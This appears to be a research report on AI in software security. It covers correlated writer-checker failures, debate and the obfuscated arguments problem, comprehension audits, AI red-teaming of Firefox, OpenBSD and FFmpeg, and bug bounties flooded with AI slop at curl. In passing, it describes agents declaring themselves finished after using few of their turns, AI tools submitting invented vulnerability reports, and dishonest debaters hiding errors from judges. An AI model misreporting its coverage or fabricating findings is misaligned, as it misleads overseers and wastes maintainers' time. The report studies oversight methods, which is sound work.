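The last term is the covariance, which is positive when the writer tends to make mistakes on the tasks where the checker tends to miss them. Say half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. The writer introduces a flaw in 2% of easy tasks and 18% of hard ones, or 10% on average. The checker misses 5% of flaws in easy tasks and 35% in hard ones, or 20% on average. Multiplying the averages gives 2%, but 3.2% of programs will ship with a flaw, because most flaws occur in the tasks where the checker is weakest.

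Dividing 3.2 by 2 gives 1.6, a ratio that Ghanem proposes as a measure of how strongly a writer and checker tend to fail together. A company could estimate this ratio by testing its reviewer on flaws from its own model and on flaws from elsewhere. Ghanem reports no measurements of it. The paper's larger claim is a hypothesis that models with shared training data will fail together when they write, defend and attack software.

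*Broken by Default* (2026) describes an experiment in which models reviewed 89 of their own programs, all of which an automated solver had proved vulnerable. The models recognized 70 as vulnerable and missed 19, or 21%, so they could apparently spot many flaws that they had failed to avoid while writing. But because every program was vulnerable, a model that called all of them vulnerable would have scored 100%. The miss rate also can't show whether errors in reviewing are correlated with errors in writing without a comparison with other code.

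There is better evidence that AI writers make the same mistakes as each other. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote the same missile-launch program, this time with AI agents using 23 models and three programming languages. The researchers ran the 48 versions that passed an initial screening on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times. Independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

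Taking the majority answer from groups of three versions still cut average failures from 387 per million inputs to 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the benefit was smaller. A vote among five AI-written versions raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain expected if the versions had failed independently. Both studies tested redundancy among writers of code, not reviewers. The missile-launch experiment also used random inputs, whereas an attacker would look for one on which most versions fail.

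More capable models may not solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) compared the answers of 130 models on difficult multiple-choice questions. Accurate models often agree just because they are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The remaining agreement rose with capability, even between models from different developers. In a separate test, AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, after controlling for those models' accuracy. The models studied are now old, and nobody has shown that the trend holds for finding vulnerabilities.

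Evidence on pairs of AI reviewers is thin. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that one model had written. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so the gain may reflect that model's skill rather than its different blind spots. Song also could not verify the origin of some records for the same-model reviews.

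Results on CWE-bench also hint that variety helps. The three leading agents together solved 226 of the 250 tasks, while the best of them alone solved 198. The comparison favours the group, because it had 12 attempts at each task and the single agent had four. All 11 agents in the study also failed the same 20 tasks, just as every model tested on the Last Secure Code Benchmark failed the same 252 tasks.

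*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents can replace human inspection, but accepts that a writer and reviewer from the same model family may share blind spots. It recommends requiring several agents, perhaps with different models, to agree before a change goes through. Conventional tools such as static analysers fail in different ways from language models, but their coverage can be poor. CodeQL, a widely used analyser, detected none of the 90 proven flaws in *Broken by Default*. Human reviewers also differ from models, although Ghanem points out that they lose some of this independence if they read the AI's verdict before forming their own.

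### Critique and debate

Besides approving or rejecting code, a reviewer can try to write an exploit for it. The claim "this code is safe" means that no input will break its security, so one working exploit refutes it. The judge can run the exploit and see whether it works without understanding the code. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call this kind of success self-certifying. Finding an exploit during review also removes the delay that makes latent defects hard to train against.

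Failing to find a flaw in code, like passing a security test, does not show that the code is safe. Developers who train models with critics can reward a critic for each working exploit and penalize the model that wrote the flawed code. But if no critic breaks a program, the model that wrote it gets the same score whether the program is safe or just hard to attack.

Often a critic has no exploit to run. It may suspect that a design is weak, or that a contract clause will fail under conditions that have not yet arisen, and must then persuade the judge by argument. McAleese and colleagues suggest that a single round of critique may be much weaker than a longer exchange such as debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. In one version, an AI system defends a claim by splitting it into smaller claims. Its opponent picks one it thinks is false, and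 the defender splits that one in turn. They continue until they disagree about something the judge can check directly, such as whether a particular line rejects bad file names.

Debate works only if the opponent can find the false step. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, which had come up in experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can build a long argument for a false conclusion in which no one, including the debater, can find the error. Suppose an argument that a program is safe has 100 steps and one is false. An opponent who has to guess will pick a true step 99 times in 100, and the debater will defend it successfully. The opponent could say there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

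*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 paper by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, changes the opponent's job. One system, the prover, still splits the claim into steps. Its opponent, the estimator, gives each step a probability of being true instead of having to name a false step. The prover must then challenge one of these estimates as too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that step.

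In the example, the estimator could give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all hold is only about 37%, so the judge has no good reason to accept the conclusion. To win, the prover must show where the estimates are wrong, which it can't do if it can't locate the error. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent.

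The main assumption is stability, which means that a true claim must have a supporting argument whose conclusion still holds after small changes in the probabilities of its steps. Many security arguments may not meet this condition. If a program is safe only when 1,000 separate checks all work, lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99.9% cuts the chance that the program is safe to about 37%. The method also relies on training that produces skilled debaters and on a judge who answers the smallest questions correctly. The result is mathematical, so how well the method would work on real code is not yet known.

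### Auditing whether people understand the work

Even with AI reviewers and debates, a person at the company is usually still responsible for accepting the work, and that person may know little about it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as writing "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The paper proposes that independent auditors test whether the people responsible for AI-assisted research understand what they have accepted.

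An auditor would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, and question the team about it without letting them use AI. The team would need to understand the design and the code's behaviour thoroughly, and the main results well. They would not have to explain model behaviour that nobody in the field understands. If the team failed, it would have to stop work on that piece and on any release that depended on it until it had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, it would lose its permission to release and have to roll back affected releases.

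A reviewer can understand code and still miss its flaws, just as experienced developers have introduced plenty of vulnerabilities into code they wrote themselves. An audit might help most where the flaw is a missing policy. For instance, an auditor who asks which settings are secret forces someone to decide, and could expose a mistake like Syft's printable password before release.

According to the proposal, audits should add only modest overhead because auditors would examine a sample of the work. CriticGPT's contractors spent 50 minutes on each short example. At that pace, a company whose models wrote 1,000 programs a day would need about 833 hours of human reading daily, or more than 100 full-time reviewers, to read them all. Auditing 1% of the programs would take a little over eight hours a day but leave 990 unread.

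The audits would therefore have to change how people treat the work that no auditor examines. The paper cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. If audits have the same effect, much of the burden will fall on the teams, who will have to spend time understanding work they could otherwise have approved at once. A failed audit would also delay releases, which gives a company racing its competitors a reason to keep the pass mark low.

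## What does red-teaming find, and what does it miss?

Red-teaming is an authorised attack on a system or output to find its flaws before a hostile party does. In 2026, AI red-teamers found flaws that had survived decades of expert review and automated testing. Most of the documented flaws they found are errors in how a program handles memory, which a machine can confirm. AI red-teamers are much worse at noticing that a program breaks an unwritten rule, such as who may see which records, and AI coding agents often get those rules wrong.

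A red-teamer has to show that someone can trigger a flaw, whereas a reviewer can object to code after only reading it. For the ZIP unpacker from the first section, a reviewer might remark that nothing checks the file names, but a red-teamer would build a malicious archive, unpack it and show that a file landed outside the folder.

This requirement matters even more when AI does the searching, because a model can produce plausible but false reports faster than people can check them. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes early experiments in which models such as GPT-4 read risky parts of Firefox's code. They produced too many false reports for the method to be practical on a large scale. Mozilla's later agents could write a test, run it against the browser and drop any suspected flaw they failed to reproduce.

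### How an AI-run search works

In April 2026, Anthropic published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had given only to selected companies and open-source developers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how they used it to look for zero-days in heavily tested software. Each search had five steps:

1. The model ranks every file in the project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. Code that reads raw data from the internet ranks high. Agents start with the top files, each taking a different one so that they don't all report the same bug.
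2. An agent reads its file, inside a container cut off from the internet, and guesses what might go wrong.
3. It runs the program to test the guess, and revises the guess if the program behaves correctly.
4. It either reports that it found nothing or writes a bug report with an attack that works and instructions for repeating it.
5. A fresh agent reads the report and judges whether the flaw is real and important, which removes bugs that would affect almost nobody.

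Human experts then check the most serious reports before anyone sends them to the software's developers.

Testers disagree about how much they need to demonstrate. Mozilla usually stops once a test makes the browser mishandle memory in a dangerous way, because it assumes a determined attacker could exploit the error. It uses the time saved to find more such errors. Carlini and colleagues give a reason to go further. In FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw that a standard defence should have kept attackers from exploiting. The researchers say they might have dismissed the flaw after reading the code. But the model wrote a working exploit that gave an outsider full control of the server, which showed that the defence did not cover that part of the program.

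### Two flaws that years of testing missed

The oldest flaw found during the evaluation was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For 27 years, an attacker could have crashed any OpenBSD machine that accepted ordinary internet connections.

The flaw needed two mistakes. OpenBSD checked only one end of a range of numbers sent by the other computer, which is normally harmless. A later step could fail only if one number was both below one limit and above another, which would be impossible in ordinary arithmetic. However, OpenBSD stores these numbers in a fixed amount of space, so a very large difference between two of them wraps around and changes sign. By setting the unchecked number about two billion away from its normal range, an attacker could make both comparisons true. Someone who reviewed either step alone would have had good reason to think it was safe.

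The second flaw was in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. Testers have long used fuzzing on it, which means feeding a program millions of randomly generated files and watching for crashes. FFmpeg numbers the slices that make up each video frame and reserves the number 65,535 to mean "no slice here". Real frames contain only a handful of slices, but if an attacker builds a frame with 65,536, one slice gets the reserved number and the program writes outside its own memory. A random file is very unlikely to contain such a frame.

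The underlying mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code around it. Carlini and colleagues think the vulnerability would be hard to exploit, so this case is stronger evidence of the limits of fuzzing than of danger to users. Mozilla reports a similar flaw in Firefox that fuzzers missed for years. A web page could overflow a counter by adding more than 65,535 rows to a table.

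The researchers ran about a thousand searches on OpenBSD for a total of less than $20,000, which also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed, so the cost of finding the flaw has to include the runs that found nothing. An attacker faces the same uncertainty but can stop at the first useful flaw, while a defender has to keep paying to find the rest.

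### Searching Firefox again

Flaws can remain after a good search, as Firefox shows. In early 2026, Anthropic used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to examine the browser for two weeks. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. Firefox 148 included the fixes.

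Two versions later, Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla had found with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes this as over ten times the number from the earlier search. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 (66%) high-severity, compared with 64% in the first search, so the increase did not come from counting minor bugs.

If all 271 flaws already existed during the first search, that search caught less than 8% of the 293 found in total. New code may have introduced some of them, but probably not most. Mozilla's published sample of recently fixed bugs includes one that was 15 years old and another that was 20. A developer who assumed the first search had found every flaw would have left hundreds of vulnerabilities in a browser that experts had been attacking for decades.

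The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the newer model, because Mozilla also built its own search system after the first audit, using its existing fuzzing tools. In a trial of this system, the older model, Opus 4.6, found many more unknown vulnerabilities, so better tools account for some of the difference. Mozilla gives no count for that trial.

The two searches also covered the code differently. In the first, Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files. In the second, Mozilla pointed its agents at files and functions chosen by human judgement and automatic signals, and adjusted the system as its engineers responded to the reports. Neither company has published the number of runs or the computing cost for Firefox, so outsiders cannot compare how many flaws each search found for the same effort.

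Later searches kept finding flaws in Firefox. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* reports that an OpenAI model found 81 undisclosed flaws. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tools helped find the flaws behind 167 fixes in an October release. The two figures may overlap, so they can't be added.

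CVE counts are an even worse guide to whether Firefox is running out of flaws. Braun and Kerschbaumer explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026) that Mozilla used to group the memory flaws it found internally under a single CVE but now publishes a separate advisory for each. The CVE count could therefore rise even if the number of flaws stayed the same.

### Flaws that no machine can confirm

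The searches for memory errors produced few false alarms largely because of a tool called AddressSanitizer. Developers build it into a test copy of a program, where it reports any attempt to read or write memory that the program should not touch. An agent that suspects such an error can run its attack to check reliably whether the error is real. All 112 reports that Anthropic sent Mozilla from the first Firefox search described real bugs.

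Only 22 of the 112 were security flaws. AddressSanitizer detects errors, but someone still has to judge whether an attacker could gain from them.

Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because they are so easy to confirm. Logic errors are harder to confirm because they are gaps between what the code does and what its specification or security rules require, and the same behavior may look fine in another setting. Mythos Preview also found many logic errors, including ways to log in without a password, but the researchers had no near-perfect test for them.

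A flaw in Graylog, a program for managing records of computer activity, was hard to detect because a forbidden request got the same successful response as a permitted one. Ordinary users could create access tokens for their own accounts, but they could also create one for an administrator and then act with the administrator's powers. A test can tell the two requests apart only if it checks who made the request and whose token it was, and includes the rule that users should not create tokens for each other.

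In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built AnonVul, a benchmark based on 132 real flaws of this kind. For each flaw, they specified the rule the program broke, had people check the specification against the original code and its fix, and built a hidden monitor to detect that violation. The monitors made no errors that the researchers could find, but each depended on people already knowing the flaw, so someone searching for unknown flaws would not have one.

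The best of six agents, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23% of its attempts. All six together found 63 of the 132 flaws. Access to the source code helped, raising the average success rate from 11% to 18%. These tests used fairly short searches of 20 minutes and $5, so the researchers chose ten unsolved flaws and allowed an hour and $50 for each attempt. Only eight of 160 attempts succeeded, and five of those finished within the original limits. (The set included GPT-6 Astra, the newest model they tried, but its provider's safeguards blocked every attempt.)

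Agents failed most often because they did not work out the rule, which accounted for 35% of failed attempts overall and 59% of Opus 4.8's. More time does little to help an agent that doesn't know what would count as a violation. In one task, a user with read-only access to a project could download a release that its owners had not published. GPT-5.4 found four real defects in the program but never realised that the release was unpublished or that this user should not have it.

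The agents also did much better when they could recognise the software. Yang and colleagues had removed product names and other clues from the programs. When they restored these for 20 of the flaws, the success rate rose from 21% to 41%. Results from famous open-source projects may therefore overstate how well an agent would test a program that an AI system has just written.

In November 2025, an access-control flaw in OpenReview, a website that runs peer review for research conferences, exposed the identities of people connected with more than 10,000 papers. Some people who obtained the data harassed reviewers or tried to bribe them. Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) use this case in *ABSENTIA* to introduce a method for finding such flaws.

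The system first lists every route by which a request can enter a web application. For each route, an agent infers what the code is supposed to guarantee, for example that users can see only their own invoices. The agent then tries to describe a request that would break the guarantee. This is closer to review than to full red-teaming, because the system never runs the application and people have to confirm its reports.

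Of 30 known flaws, two conventional static analysers found none, and an agent told only to audit the whole application found three. The same model found 18 when it checked the routes one by one, and 19 when it also had to describe the request that would break each guarantee. With 30 cases, most of them run once, the difference between 18 and 19 means little, but the rise from three to 18 is too large to be chance. Most of the improvement came from covering the application systematically.

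With no automated check on its findings, the full system produced an average of 77 reports per application. A second model judged 51% of a sample correct, and a human expert confirmed 42% of a smaller sample. If about half the reports are wrong, a developer has to examine nearly 40 false ones for each application, compared with none in the first Firefox search.

False alarms can be less common than this. Security firms and Anthropic staff checked 1,752 reports that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in more than 1,000 open-source projects. They found 90.6% of the reports valid and agreed with the model's severity rating for 62.4%. But Anthropic doesn't separate memory errors from logic errors, so the figures don't show how often the model is right when it has no automatic check.

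Misread requirements are even harder to catch. Suppose a customer wants each manager to see only their own team's salaries, but an AI system builds a program that shows every manager everyone's salary. If the code and its documentation both follow the wrong reading, an agent that infers the rules from them will find nothing to report. Only someone who knows what the customer meant can recognise the flaw. None of these studies measures how often red-teamers catch these errors.

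Automatic checks help most with memory errors, the type of flaw that AI coding agents already avoid most often. AddressSanitizer would not flag a password in a published report, because printing text is normal program behavior.

### Where testers look and what they may break

A search can find flaws only in the places it covers. Mythos Preview gives its lowest rank to files that seem to have nothing to attack, such as a file that only defines constants. This is sensible when resources are limited, but Syft's printable password came from nine lines that define settings, and an agent looking for code that handles dangerous input could easily leave such a file until last.

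Agents may also stop before using their full budget. Duarte and colleagues gave their undirected agent 200 turns per application, but it used 59 on average and usually ended by declaring itself finished. Such a declaration is therefore weak evidence that the agent looked everywhere. An overseer would learn more from a record of which routes or files it examined.

Testers are also limited by what they have permission to do. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), people and AI agents attacked a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. The rules barred the agents from attacking outside suppliers and cloud providers, and from doing anything that might interrupt services, permanently corrupt data, lock users out or trick staff. An attacker would ignore these limits. If a tester had found the OpenBSD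 flaw on that network, the rules would have kept them from demonstrating it, because doing so crashes the machine.

Testers can avoid this problem by attacking a copy, as Carlini and colleagues did. But a copy of the software doesn't include the whole system it runs on. On the university network, people got in through weak or default passwords and outdated servers, which a tester with only the source code would not have seen.

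Finally, a tester may find a real flaw but fail to exploit it. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, Mythos Preview found errors that an attacker could trigger remotely, but Linux's layered defences stopped it from exploiting any of them. Such flaws still need fixing, because a later attacker may be able to use them in combination with others. In nearly a dozen other cases, the model combined two to four vulnerabilities to gain full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary user account.

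Failed attacks can be informative if someone reads the logs. Outside researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox, which isolates a website's code from the rest of the browser, by changing basic objects that the browser's trusted part relied on. In response, Mozilla made those objects unchangeable by default. Its logs later showed agents trying this kind of attack many times and failing because of the change. Such logs are better evidence than a bare report of "no flaws found" because they show which attack the agents tried and why it failed. A later section covers the statistical part of how much confidence a search that finds nothing should give.

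### AI and human testers compared

The university study is one of the few to set AI agents and professionals the same task on a live system. Lin and colleagues recruited ten security professionals, paid each $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. They compared the professionals with several existing agents and with ARTEMIS, a system the researchers built that divides the work among many agents. Two versions of ARTEMIS, using different models, ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only what each found in the first ten hours.

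The better version came second overall, with nine valid findings out of 11 submitted. The other version came seventh, with six valid findings out of 11. The people each submitted between three and 13 valid findings, and eight of the ten submitted no false ones. The scoring gave extra credit for difficult attacks and serious flaws, so a different scoring rule could have changed the order.

The cheaper version of ARTEMIS, which came seventh, cost about $18 an hour. The version that came second, the best of the agents in this study, cost $59 an hour, close to the $60 that the researchers give for a professional.

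People and agents missed different things. Eight of the ten people found a way to take control of Windows machines through a remote-access tool, but ARTEMIS struggled with the tool's graphical interface and reported minor problems instead. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the people got into. The server's outdated login page wouldn't open in modern browsers, so the people gave up, while ARTEMIS reached it from the command line.

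The professionals also differed in what they found. Together they found 49 distinct vulnerabilities. Most of the professionals found the same two, but most of the other vulnerabilities were each found by only one or two people. Even the most productive person found only about a quarter of the total. If a company hires one tester and fixes everything in the report, its systems may still have most of their findable flaws, and a second tester, human or AI, would probably find new ones.

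ARTEMIS missed vulnerabilities more because it didn't look in the right places than because it lacked the skill to find them. When researchers gave one version hints about four vulnerabilities that human testers had found and it had missed, it found each of them at least once. Other agents stopped early. One finished in under 20 minutes, while the human testers kept finding flaws throughout their ten hours.

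The study has too few participants for reliable statistics. Ten hours is short for this work, which usually takes one or two weeks. The university's staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems with Mythos Preview, and its team considers the model's rate of false alarms better than that of human testers. Anthropic reports this opinion without giving the two rates, and the rate of false alarms does not measure how many flaws the model missed.

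## Do bug bounties find flaws before attackers do?

Bug bounties find many flaws that a company's own staff miss. It is hard to say how often they find flaws before attackers do, because attackers do not publish what they know. AI tools first flooded some bounties with convincing but false reports, then began finding real flaws faster than people can deal with them.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report valid flaws. Suppose a company offers one for the ZIP unpacker from the first section. A bug hunter notices the unchecked file names and sends the company a private report with a working attack. The company's security staff repeat the attack, judge how serious the flaw is, and check whether anyone has already reported it. If the flaw is real and new, the company pays. The hunter usually agrees to keep the flaw secret until a fix is ready.

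Google's bounty works much like this, as Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) explain in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*. A public table lists the maximum reward for each type of flaw and each class of system. Google's reviewers then adjust the payment based on how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how good the report is. Most reports don't reveal a bug that Google needs to fix. In 2023, Google paid 632 people from 68 countries.

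A company pays a red team the same fee whatever the team finds, but a bounty hunter who finds no flaws goes unpaid, so the hunter bears the risk of an unsuccessful search. In return, the company gives up control over where people look, and it rarely hears about the attacks that failed. It also has to pay its own staff to check every report, including the worthless ones.

### What the rewards buy

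Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, studied about three years of bounties for two browsers. Google spent around $580,000 on 501 rewards for Chrome (roughly $1,160 each), and Mozilla around $570,000 on 190 rewards for Firefox ($3,000 each). Bounty reports accounted for 28% of the vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. They concluded that both bounties compared well with the cost of hiring full-time security researchers. This was partly because hunters earned so little, as the most common number of rewards per winner was one.

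Companies benefit from a large crowd because each hunter soon runs out of things to find. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public bounties on HackerOne, a company that hosts them for other organisations. Bounties with twice as many hunters had slightly more than twice as many finds. For one hunter working on one bounty, the researchers modelled the expected payoff from going as far as the k-th flaw as

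U(k) = P(k) × R(k),

where P(k) is how often hunters get that far and R(k) is the total reward they have earned by then. In the data, P(k) fell in proportion to k^−1.85 and R(k) grew in proportion to k^1.40, so the payoff fell as k^−0.45. For example, hunters reached a tenth flaw about 70 times less often than a first, but their total reward was only about 25 times larger, so the expected payoff was around a third as large. When the researchers counted each hunter's finds across all 35 bounties, the payoff rose slowly with k. Hunters therefore do better by moving on.

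New bounties draw hunters away from old ones. Each new bounty was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one in the month it opened. The rate of discovery usually peaked within weeks of a bounty's launch and then declined in proportion to t^−0.4, so the rate after ten months was about 40% of the rate after one. If reports to a bounty dwindle, the software may have few easy flaws left, or the hunters may have gone elsewhere.

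Higher rewards can bring them back, at least for the most valuable flaws. In July 2024, Google raised its top reward from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before this change with the six months after it. Vulnerability reports rose from roughly 37 a month to roughly 50. Reports in the most sensitive class of systems rose much more, from six in the earlier 18 months to 20 in the later six months.

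The researchers summarise this with an elasticity, the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in average pay. It was about 0.2 for all vulnerabilities, so doubling the pay went with about 20% more reports. It was 7.2 for the most sensitive systems, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 32. Experienced hunters shifted towards these systems, and a small number of very productive newcomers joined.

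Two other Google bounties, whose rewards did not change, showed no significant increase, which makes it more likely that higher rewards caused the increase in the first. But Google also launched a separate cloud bounty in October 2024, and six months is a short period for measuring work that can take months. Some of the extra effort may have been diverted from other companies' bounties, in which case Google benefited more than software users as a whole did.

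### Do hunters and attackers find the same flaws?

A bounty report prevents an attack only if an attacker would have found and used the flaw before somebody else got it fixed. Researchers cannot observe this directly, so they often measure rediscovery, the rate at which two people independently find the same flaw.

Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, analysed 25,358 security reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 for Firefox. Among flaws in versions that ordinary users had installed, more than one person reported 8.6% of the Chromium flaws and 9.3% of the Firefox flaws. Repeat reports tended to arrive within days of the first, after which the chance of another report dropped and stayed low for a long time. The researchers infer that software contains a limited number of flaws that are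 easy to find, and others that can stay hidden for years.

These rates probably miss some rediscoveries. Bounty programs typically don't pay for duplicates, so a hunter who learns that a flaw is already known has little reason to report it. A quick fix also removes the flaw before a second hunter can find it. The rates also leave out attackers' discoveries, which matter most here, because attackers don't file reports.

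Two studies from 2017 reached different conclusions about how often different people find the same flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, studied exploits that a private group had kept secret and found little overlap with flaws that others had made public. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris instead looked for duplicates among reported flaws and, according to Atefi and colleagues, found rediscovery to be more common than the 1% to 9% in earlier work.

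The studies' results differ partly because they started from different sets of flaws. A flaw that has stayed in a secret collection is likely to be hard to find, while public bug reports include plenty of easy ones. The starting set also changes what a given rediscovery rate means. Suppose attackers know of 20 flaws in a browser, hunters report 100, and nine flaws are on both lists. Only 9% of the hunters' reports cover flaws the attackers knew about, but fixing those nine removes 45% of the attackers' flaws. A bounty can therefore take away a large share of attackers' flaws even if the rediscovery rate among its reports is low.

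Atefi and colleagues also compared hunters' reports with flaws that attackers are known to have used. All 37 exploited Chromium flaws they identified affected released versions, compared with 79% of hunters' reports. Most of the 18 exploited Firefox flaws had the highest severity rating, compared with about a quarter of hunters' reports. Attackers most often exploited XPConnect, which links JavaScript to the browser's own code, but hunters rarely reported flaws there. These patterns are uncertain because so few attacks are known, but they suggest that hunters spend much of their time on flaws attackers do not use.

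AI may be increasing the overlap, because many people now run similar models on the same code. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public record of flaws that its models had found in other organisations' software. In 18 cases, the developers had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Only two of the record's 2,736 entries were marked as duplicates, but developers had not yet confirmed a fix for most of the rest. Anthropic had reported less than a tenth of its 26,153 findings to developers, and Garrity expects other people to find more of the same flaws while the remainder wait to be reported. This is evidence of some overlap, but it does not give a rate comparable with the figures from before AI.

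### What happened to curl's bounty

The best-documented conflict between bug bounties and AI happened at curl, a free program and library for transferring data over the internet. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion.

The bounty opened in April 2019. Over nearly seven years it paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or around $1,150 each. For most of that time, more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities, but according to Stenberg the share fell below 5% in 2025.

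Many of the bad reports were what programmers call AI slop, which is fluent, well-organised text that describes no real flaw. *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, a list that Stenberg keeps under the username bagder, includes a "critical" report that the code changes for a known flaw were visible on the internet, which is true of all curl's code changes because curl is open source.

*AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) says that about 20% of curl's reports were recognised as AI slop by mid-2025. If about 5% were valid, the remaining three quarters were wrong without being obvious slop. Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of those reporters too, but thought that earlier bug hunters might have already found the easy flaws.

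The curl project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". But money cannot be the whole explanation, because other open-source projects with paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node, had seen no meaningful increase in reports, according to HackerOne's figures.

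AI was also helping curl. By January, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. The security company AISLE reports that its AI system produced 29 valid findings in autumn 2025, five of which became CVEs.

The number of reports dropped only briefly after the payments ended. By late May, curl was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025, and the reports were much better. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of one of Stenberg's posts, gives a confirmation rate of 15% to 16%, about the same as before the flood. Stenberg writes that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring, even though every recent report has involved AI to some extent. Ending the rewards may have driven away some of the worst reporters, but AI tools improved over the same months, so it's unclear from curl's case how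 much either change helped.

In May, curl also received a report from Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that made many of the finds in the previous section. Someone with access had run it on 178,000 lines of curl's code. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg's team spent several hours on them and agreed that one was a vulnerability, which they rated low-severity. Three of the others were limitations that curl's documentation already mentioned, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing. Earlier AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, although there was more to find when they were run.

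Curl still had many vulnerabilities, although the result seemed to show that few were left. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that the next release fixed 18, a record for the project. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used a newer scanning system to find a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it. An attack would have been very difficult, but this was curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023.

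In November, the same system sent curl 45 more suspected vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and rejected four. By then the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as the bounty had ever paid for. Most were minor, but curl had found them without paying any rewards after January.

### What it costs to check reports

Suppose a team receives 100 reports and needs two hours to check each, or 200 hours in total. If 5% are valid, the team finds five vulnerabilities, which works out to 40 hours each, and spends 190 hours on invalid reports. If 50% are valid, it finds 50 vulnerabilities at four hours each. In general, the checking time per valid flaw is the time per report divided by the share of reports that are valid.

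The checking can cost more than the rewards. At $60 an hour, the rate Lin and colleagues gave for a professional tester, 200 hours of checking would cost $12,000, while five rewards at curl's average would total about $5,750.

Poor reports also delay good ones. A team that can spend 40 hours a week on checking would take five weeks to clear the queue, and in that time attackers could find a serious flaw described in the last report. Sorting reports by how professional they look no longer helps much because, as Ding and colleagues point out, anyone can now generate the clear writing that used to suggest careful work. An AI tool can also present an old flaw as new, and if developers fixed that flaw without announcing it, a reviewer has no public record to check the claim against.

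Better reports can mean more work, because each real flaw needs a fix. At curl, someone also has to trace when the flaw first appeared and write a public advisory. If this work takes eight hours per flaw, the queue with five valid reports takes 240 hours in total, and the queue with 50 takes 600. The team with 50 fixes far more flaws but may still fall behind.

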